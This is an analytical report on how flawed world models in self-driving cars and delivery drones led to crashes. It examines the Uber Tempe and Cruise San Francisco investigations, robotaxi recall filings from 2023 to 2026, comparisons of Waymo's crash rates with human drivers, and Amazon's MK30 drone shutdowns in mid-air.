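The evidence against the operator is strong. Her account was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, looking up only about a second before impact. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car at the same time of night could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. At 45 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would have had less time, but probably still enough.

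All of this is compatible with the world-model account, which explains something different. The NTSB reasoned that an unfinished driving system will make mistakes, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it, and the operator was the main safeguard. The modelling choices explain why the car needed a safeguard on an ordinary road in good weather. That explanation matters more when a machine has no one in the driver's seat.

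The failures were also connected. Uber could tolerate a weak response to emergencies because it expected the operator to act, but the system did not alert the operator when it began suppressing its brakes, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Operators also learn not to watch a car that handles nearly everything, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In late 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

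Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company also used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers when training operators. But it had not included jaywalking in the software's list of pedestrian goals. After the crash, Uber added it and changed the rules on track history and emergency braking.

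### San Francisco: a person the car lost

After California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the San Francisco crash. Cruise (2024) later submitted Exponent's analysis to the state's utilities regulator with many passages blacked out.

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both set off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

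The car's perception had worked well up to the first collision. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But Exponent found that the planner checked only whether either would enter the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other or what would happen to the woman if they did. This was assumed behaviour, one of the kinds of simplification set out earlier, because the model treated each road user's future as independent of the others'.

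Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software began to classify and track the pedestrian only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car braked and steered slightly to the right 0.25 seconds before contact, because it detected something in the space ahead, and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her.

Cruise had avoided one of Uber's mistakes. After a collision, its software treated any small or unidentified object as a vulnerable person, so the unreliable label for the pedestrian did not affect what the car did next. But the software got her position wrong. It used her last tracked location to work out which part of the car had hit her. The car's body hid most of her from the relevant lidars, which could detect only a raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software concluded that the impact had been on the side.

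That conclusion determined how the car responded. After a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. After a side collision, it was designed to pull over into the outermost lane, clear of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but the stored map had mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software did not accept it as a suitable place to stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again 0.05 seconds later, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

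A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body's resistance set off the traction control at 3.8 seconds. The car finally stopped because a fault monitor, which had no representation of pedestrians, detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop.

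The car therefore dragged the pedestrian only because its software made three false assumptions at once: that the impact was on the side, that the car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop, and that nothing was underneath it. The second came from a fact missing from the map, and the other two were never checked. The traction control and wheel sensors gave evidence that the way was not clear, but the software that chose the manoeuvre did not use it.

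### Could the car have missed her?

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes this in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He combined the timelines in Exponent's analysis with those in a parallel report by Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel.

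The disagreement is about how to interpret Exponent's calculation that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her completely. Koopman takes this to mean that a prompt reaction to her arrival in the lane would have been enough. That is true only if the reaction were instantaneous, because she landed in the lane, 6.55 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before impact. A car that waited for her to appear there had no time to process what its sensors detected and still avoid her completely.

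Koopman's case is stronger if the car could have reacted earlier. The Nissan hit the pedestrian in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, which left 2.1 seconds to begin braking. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that reacting to the Nissan's collision might not have helped. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, so by those figures even the quickest response takes 3.1 seconds, longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, excusing the car at one point because a human could not have reacted so fast and at another because the technology is immature.

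Koopman also notes that earlier, while the woman was crossing the car's own lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left the car less time to respond to anything unexpected. Koopman argues that the acceleration may also have broken a California law requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. If a planner scores only the most likely future, its score doesn't reward leaving extra time for other outcomes.

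There is little dispute about the second movement. Exponent itself says that an attentive human would have known that something had hit the car and would have checked before driving on. Koopman says the car in effect forgot a pedestrian who had been a few feet away moments earlier, and argues that a system should not treat someone as absent merely because it has lost track of them. On this view, a car should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under it, before it moves again. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over because its design did not require it to wait for them.

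Stanford CIS (2024), a Stanford centre that studies law and technology, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent acknowledges that it relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee their accuracy. These warnings apply mostly to Exponent's judgement that the first impact was probably unavoidable, which helps Cruise, its client. The findings about the side impact, the map and the visible legs are more credible because they count against Cruise.

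### An earlier case: two robots at a junction

Researchers had described a similar failure ten years before the Tempe crash. In November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles took part in the Urban Challenge, a race that the US defence research agency DARPA held on the streets of a disused air base. MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's, Skynet, collided at low speed. Both finished the race, and the two teams pooled their logs to write a joint paper. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) traced how each car had represented the other.

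Talos classified objects only as static or moving, with no separate category for vehicles, and counted an object as moving only above 3 metres a second. The team had set the threshold that high because stationary objects can appear to move as the robot's viewpoint changes. Skynet was creeping forward at about 1.5 metres a second, so Talos treated it as a group of static obstacles and neither predicted its path nor gave way. Talos planned a path past Skynet, turned in ahead of it, and could not stop when Skynet rolled into the gap.

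Skynet's world model had a different flaw. Skynet had been stopping and starting because of errors in its model of some nearby concrete barriers, one of which had made a phantom obstacle appear in its lane. When Talos drove round Skynet's left side, Skynet's planner ignored Talos because it was outside the polygon representing Skynet's lane. Skynet began to track Talos as a moving object only a second before they touched. A software bug had also made the lane 3 metres too wide in Talos's map, and without that bug Talos would have waited in the queue.

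The threshold in Talos and the "other" label in Uber's car are much the same simplification. Both were adopted to reduce false alarms, which they did by treating doubtful objects as stationary, so the planner could not allow for the possibility that these objects might move. Talos had made the same mistake earlier that day, when it hit Caroline, another team's car, which had also been moving slowly towards it. Fletcher and colleagues could connect the two collisions because they reviewed logs and video from the whole six-hour race.

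### From one crash to a rate

Detailed logs let investigators establish the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. In Tempe, the system detected an emergency only after the deadline for braking had passed, so the suppression of braking cannot have made the car miss that deadline. In San Francisco, the car set off again after stopping, so the Nissan's behaviour does not explain the dragging. Engineers can also test a suspected cause by replaying recorded sensor data through altered software, but this shows only what the altered software would have done in that one scene.

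A brief or incomplete crash record can hide this kind of failure. Koopman recounts that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. Anyone relying on them would have learned that a human driver started the collision, but not about the later failure.

An investigation of a single crash cannot show how often such crashes happen. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. If such injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million. Uber's record also reveals little about the rate. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. That count leaves out every time the software mispredicted what a pedestrian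 would do but the operator took over or the pedestrian got out of the way.

Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running simulations to estimate how often its own failure might recur. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, Cruise estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. This estimate covers only the fault in the car's response after a collision, not how often the cars lost track of a person without hitting anyone.

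## What robotaxi recall reports say, 2023 to 2026

Investigations as detailed as those in Tempe and San Francisco are rare, but robotaxi companies have filed recall reports with NHTSA on many smaller failures, most of which injured nobody. Each report describes the defect, its chronology and the remedy, and gives the number of vehicles affected. The reports are the best public record of how the world models of working robotaxis go wrong, but not of how often they do.

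Each company owns its whole fleet and fixes the defect by sending out new software, often before it files the recall report, so the cars rarely go to a garage. Since every car runs the same software, companies routinely enter "100%" for the share of vehicles with the defect. The number of cars recalled is therefore the size of the fleet, and a single event can lead to a recall of thousands of cars.

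### Wrong predictions about other vehicles

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle. The software had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid its front section, and then the bus slowed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would keep moving with it. The car began to brake too late, although the rear section was in view and slowing.

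This is a case of assumed behaviour. A model that treats a bus as two linked sections usually predicts its motion better than one that treats it as a single box, because the rear of a bus follows the front. Here, a cruder model that tracked only the visible rear would probably have braked sooner. Six months later, in the dragging incident, Cruise's software made the opposite mistake by losing track of a person its sensors could barely detect. A world model has to keep track of things that are out of sight and correct its estimates when visible evidence contradicts them.

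In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane struck it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

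Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion as the cause but does not describe what the cars predicted. The fault arose only when the towed vehicle was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", so the software probably predicted that the pickup would fall back into line, as towed vehicles normally do.

This configuration may be exceptionally rare, as Waymo said, but even rare errors can come in clusters because every car in a robotaxi fleet shares one world model. If one car misjudges an odd sight, a second car that encounters the same scene is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well get it right. This clustering also weakens any crash-rate calculation that treats events as independent, such as the confidence interval given earlier for Cruise's pedestrian injuries.

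Waymo's school bus recall followed a release, deployed broadly in mid-September 2025, that improved how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The two rules had coexisted before the release. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

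Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations for passing school buses and no collisions. In the earliest known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses.

The car had detected the bus and correctly begun to yield, but it mispredicted what the bus driver was trying to do. The planner's response was reasonable given that prediction. Waymo says the planner no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying put for a school bus. This rule can protect against a bad prediction without correcting it. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

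Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a similar prediction error. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a car pulled slowly out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep coming, so it slowed and steered right (Carrier Management, 2025). The other driver stopped to let it pass, and the two vehicles collided. No one was injured.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the robotaxi's prediction that the car would pull out as "inaccurately confident". The prediction was reasonable, but the robotaxi erred by committing to a path that worked only if the car did pull out.

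Zoox found in simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph, so it resumed driverless service only in areas without faster roads while it worked on new software. This restriction made the same wrong prediction less dangerous. Zoox didn't explain why the problem depended on speed, but a car braking hard needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph and only 9 from 25 mph, so a slower car has more room to recover from a wrong prediction.

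### Objects the cars detected but misjudged

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers pulled over in a Phoenix alley and drove into a wooden utility pole at low speed. The car had not overlooked the pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
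- The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, the failure is an unusually clear example of a planner modeling consequences too coarsely. The car located the pole, which was not moving, and erred only in predicting what would happen if it drove there. The road edge missing from the map also contributed, because a mapped edge would have kept the car away from the pole whatever the pole's score.

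The last condition may help to explain why the fault remained so long in software dating back to March 2022. A car that steers round a bin beside a pole also misses the pole, so the wrong score has no effect. Ordinary driving along the middle of an alley wouldn't reveal the fault either. The error mattered only when the planner chose a path through the pole, much as in the earlier invented example, where a planner picks the one manoeuvre that its model overrates.

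The same weakness appeared on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads. Slowing is the right response to a puddle or a rough surface, but not to water that can make the car lose control, and the software evidently didn't separate the two cases well enough.

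Waymo had no software fix ready when it filed. On the day of the event, it restricted operations, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy works only if someone correctly predicts where floods are likely, because a car that meets unexpected water may still drive into it.

The cause of Waymo's collisions with chains and gates is less clear. Its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without causing any injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. If a car failed to detect a thin chain across a driveway, it may have had no suitable category for the chain, or its sensors may have missed it. If it detected the chain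 and drove on, the fault was in predicting the consequences. Waymo does not say how many of the 16 collisions were of each kind.

The freeway recall combines two faults in the same way. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards.

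In Phoenix, the cars failed largely because they lacked information. They did not recognise the signs, but the closures were planned, so information about them existed before any car arrived. Part of Waymo's remedy was to identify such closures in advance. In the Bay Area, at least some of the cars may have recognised the cones and still rated crossing them as better than the alternative. Waymo does not name the hazards the cars were avoiding. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows a car that detects it may already be inside one.

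Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. As with the towed pickup, one gap in a shared model affected several cars at once.

Zoox recalled its cars over a comparable hazard in July 2026. An empty Zoox robotaxi had driven into heavy smoke at a fire scene that nobody had closed off with cones, then braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which leaves unclear whether the car failed to detect the smoke or detected it and did too little. A human driver has reason to stop for thick smoke across a street, even if the road beyond it might be clear.

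### People and vehicles the software lost or mislabelled

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a robotaxi that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second could stop detecting a person lying at certain spots right next to it, and so drive off.

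As in the Cruise dragging incident, the software lost track of someone on the ground, and the car treated the missing detection as a clear path. Zoox's incident came 19 months after Cruise's and involved a different vehicle, so the weakness was not unique to Cruise. Zoox had a separate system for detecting impacts and alerting its remote staff. The company cites this system as a reason the risk does not arise at higher speeds, but does not say whether it responded to the scooter.

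Later that year, Zoox reported 62 occasions when its robotaxis needlessly crossed a lane line at or near a junction, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. None led to a crash. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) names mislabelled double-parked vehicles as one cause. A driver should go round a double-parked van but wait behind one queueing for the lights, so the right action depends on the label. The other causes it names are sudden route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction, neither of which is clearly a fault in the world model.

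The table gives the size of each recall and the evidence on detection. The last column classifies each recall under the five kinds of simplification set out earlier, based on an interpretation of the company's description.

| Failure | Filed | Vehicles | Events reported | Had the car detected the object? | Kind of simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: articulated bus | 3 Apr 2023 | 300 | 1 collision | Yes | Assumed behaviour |
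| Waymo: towed pickup | 16 Feb 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions | Yes | Assumed behaviour |
| Waymo: utility pole | 10 Jun 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | Yes | Coarse consequences, missing facts |
| Zoox: creeping car | 1 May 2025 | 270 | 1 collision | Yes | Assumed behaviour |
| Waymo: chains and gates | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Unclear | Closed categories or coarse consequences |
| Zoox: fallen rider | 22 May 2025 | 270 | 1 unsafe start | Lost after detection | Unchecked beliefs |
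| Waymo: school buses | 10 Dec 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Yes | Assumed behaviour |
| Zoox: lane crossings | 22 Dec 2025 | 332 | 62 crossings | Some mislabelled | Closed categories, in part |
| Waymo: flood water | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 entry | Yes | Coarse consequences |
| Waymo: freeway construction | 2 Jul 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Not always | Missing facts, coarse consequences |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | 16 Jul 2026 | 105 | 1 entry | Unclear | Coarse consequences, probably |

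In six of the eleven recalls, the car detected the object but then misjudged it. Better sensors would probably not have prevented those failures, and an ordinary perception test might not have caught them. The software would have passed such a test in the utility pole case, because it detected the pole. To catch the error, engineers would have to test how the planner responds to a detected object when the easiest path leads straight through it.

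### What recall reports leave out

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but companies often leave it blank. Cruise did so in its report on the bus, Waymo in all six of its reports above, and Zoox in its report on the smoke. The mechanisms described here therefore come mostly from the fields for the defect and the chronology, where a company can choose how much to reveal.

A completed cause field isn't always more useful than a blank one. Zoox's stated cause for the Las Vegas crash rewords its description of the defect. Avride, another robotaxi developer, recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because they might change lanes, merge or veer without leaving a safe distance, according to *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026). Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" in which the system may make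 inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". That wording could describe a wrong prediction, a wrong map, a missed vehicle or a fault in the planner.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation of Avride, describes cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid vehicles or objects. It doesn't describe the software, so we can't tell which kind of simplification, if any, caused the 21 incidents that led to the investigation.

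Whether a failure becomes a recall also depends on negotiation between the company and the regulator. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that had braked harder than necessary, one for a cyclist alongside and one because the software wrongly expected a collision. NHTSA opened an investigation in May. Zoox updated its software that year and told the agency that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a safety defect. But it filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency. The recall covered 258 vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).

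Waymo's report on chains and gates took even longer. NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 May 2024, and Waymo filed the report on 12 May 2025, more than four months after the whole fleet had the new software. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. That may be true, but the public learned of the defect from Waymo's report only after Waymo had fixed it.

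Recall reports can change after they first appear. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) described the construction-zone recall on 19 June. The version of Waymo's report dated 2 July mentions that the company finished the software update on 29 June, so it can't be the version the journalists saw. Readers who see only the latest version may not know what Waymo first disclosed.

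The number of recalls is a poor guide to which company has the better world model. Waymo has filed more recall reports than Zoox, but its fleet is more than ten times as large. A company that investigates its own near misses, as Zoox did with its lane crossings, will file more reports than one that waits for crashes. Like NHTSA's crash reports, recall reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and they rarely show how often a car handled a similar situation correctly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more Waymo recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

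All of these filings are American. On 6 August 2025, a car from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, fell into a three-metre-deep construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. She was unharmed, and local people got her out with a ladder. Witnesses quoted in The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* said barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, but it was unclear whether the car had struck a barrier. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns* (2025) attributed its account to Chinese media.

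The fall resembles Waymo's failures with barriers and construction zones. An outdated map, an undetected fence, a misjudged drop or a mechanical fault could each have caused it, and neither account includes information about what the software detected or predicted. Baidu responded that safety was its top priority and that the fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable, but neither statement explains the fall. The fall doesn't count as a documented failure of a world model by the test used for the other cases, although it does suggest that the problems are not confined to American companies.

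### How robotaxi crash rates compare with those of human drivers

A list of failures misleads readers about safety unless they also know how the cars perform overall. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison by outside researchers. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, and covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. It gives crash rates only for Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes adequate mileage figures.

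The main difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that companies must report tiny scrapes, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the 22% for which the answer was yes or maybe. They compared Waymo's 64 remaining driverless crashes with police records from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet use them.

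Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and more recent driving but counts different crashes, mainly those involving injuries or airbag deployments. The table shows the main results of both comparisons.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to December 2024 | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
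| Teoh and colleagues | Same | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | With an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Same | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's figures correspond to about 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with only newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

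The IIHS and Waymo figures for injuries, 81% and 82%, agree less closely than they appear to, because they rest on very different estimates of human crash rates. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by nearly half, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, but together they make a large difference. The crash rate for Waymo's cars is also higher in Waymo's analysis, partly because Teoh and colleagues excluded minor crashes that they thought nobody would report.

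The advantage also varies by place. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. In IIHS's statement on the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale" and warned that federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

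Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across all US robotaxi companies. Among comparable crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car led to an injury, compared with 44% when the driverless car had someone inside and 66% for human drivers. Occupancy therefore explains about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

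Jang's study covers every company because it compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between about a fifth and just over half as large, depending on how Jang counted. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit someone else, while human drivers as a group hit others as often as they were hit. These patterns suggest that driverless cars rarely hit what is in front of them, but Jang's study can't show whether Cruise or Zoox crashed less often than human drivers, because it doesn't measure crash rates.

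The studies share a weakness with the recall reports because both rely on crash descriptions that companies write. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against separate coded fields. The descriptions omitted the injury in at least 7.5% of injury crashes and the airbag in at least 17.9% of crashes where one deployed. The wording also affected judgements about which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model reached that conclusion in only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues had people read the descriptions. The weakness probably affects their count of crashes less than their judgement that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64.

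Even an accurate crash rate would leave out most of the failures in the recall reports. All 16 collisions with chains and gates happened during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but only four of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted involved a single vehicle. At least 12 of the 16 are therefore missing, presumably because they were too minor, happened on private property or involved a supervised car. The school bus violations caused no collisions. The construction-zone entries happened on freeways, which both comparisons exclude from their human benchmarks, and Waymo's report lists no crashes among them.

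Waymo's cars can crash much less often than human drivers and still have world models with serious gaps. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, because children are seldom crossing at that moment and the car can still brake for a child it detects. Judging this failure requires knowing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on this before it decided on the school bus recall, but the company left them out of its report.

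## Delivery drones: false beliefs about height and clear air

A delivery drone, unlike a car, has to work out how high it is above the ground, and it also needs clear air along its path. Amazon's drones have had accidents involving both. The company's current model, the MK30, weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kg), takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like a plane at about 70 mph. It flies itself and drops packages from about 13 feet.

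### Two drones that switched off in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed during tests at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, according to a Bloomberg review of NTSB documents reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back towards an asphalt pad to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), its lidar, which measured its height above the ground, gave a false reading. The software then treated the drone as landed and cut power to all six propellers. The drone fell for nearly four seconds and was wrecked. Four minutes later, the same failure brought down a second drone from 183 feet (56 metres) over a taxiway.

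The drones acted on an unchecked belief. Stopping the propellers is the right action for a drone on the ground.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's entry for the accident, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". According to DroneDJ (2025), the update had made the lidar more sensitive, and in rain it could falsely indicate that the drone was on the ground.

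The sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both could be right if the NTSB relied on a single weather station. In the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later Pendleton crash, the weather data come from the airport, a nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident. Data like that could miss a passing shower. The probable cause doesn't mention rain, and Amazon later said that dust could also lead to wrong altitude data in extremely rare cases.

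### The missing contact switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, also detected the ground with squat switches, two metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in when it landed. One of Bloomberg's three anonymous sources said the navigation system confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and the sources said the switches might have prevented the crashes.

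At 217 feet nothing presses on the prongs, so two working switches would have outvoted the lidar. Suppose each sensor falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. A drone that relies on one sensor would then shut down in the air on one flight in 1,000. With a two-out-of-three vote, it would shut down only if at least two sensors were wrong at the same time, which would happen on about 3 × 0.001² of flights, or one in 330,000.

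In practice, errors are not fully independent, since mud or ice could jam both switches at once. But rain can confuse a lidar without pushing in a switch's metal prong. A second lidar running the same software might have added little protection, because the same conditions could have confused both.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna rejected the argument, calling Bloomberg's reporting misleading and saying it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had validated the design.

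Kudrna has a point, because an MK30 with switches would have run different software, and no published test shows how it would have behaved. Her claim about replicating the sensors is harder to assess without knowing when Amazon did it. If the substitute was on board in December, it failed twice in four minutes, but if it was part of the changes Amazon later made to altitude sensing, the December drones flew without it. The NTSB's probable cause doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't mention the switches.

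One of Bloomberg's sources suggested a practical reason for removing them. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' yards, while the MK30 stays in the air during deliveries. But the MK30 still has to land at its base, and the first drone was returning there to land when it shut down.

### When a bad reading is also a modelling fault

The Pendleton crashes happened because a sensor gave a bad reading and the software accepted it. One way to separate a sensor fault from a modelling fault is to ask whether the robot, given the same reading, could have avoided the crash by using other information.

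The Pendleton drone could probably have detected that its lidar reading was wrong. Descending 66 metres at 3 metres a second takes 22 seconds. If the reading fell to zero much faster than that, comparing it with those from the previous few seconds would have shown that it was impossible. Uber's software discarded the same kind of evidence in Tempe when it deleted the pedestrian's track history. The published accounts don't give the lidar readings, so the readings may have fallen at a plausible rate. In that case, the drone would have needed an independent measurement, such as one from a contact switch.

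The amount of checking a reading needs depends on what the robot will do with it. A height error of a few feet matters little while a drone is cruising. Stopping the propellers is safe only on the ground and almost impossible to undo in the air, so the drone needs stronger evidence before stopping them than before making a small correction in height.

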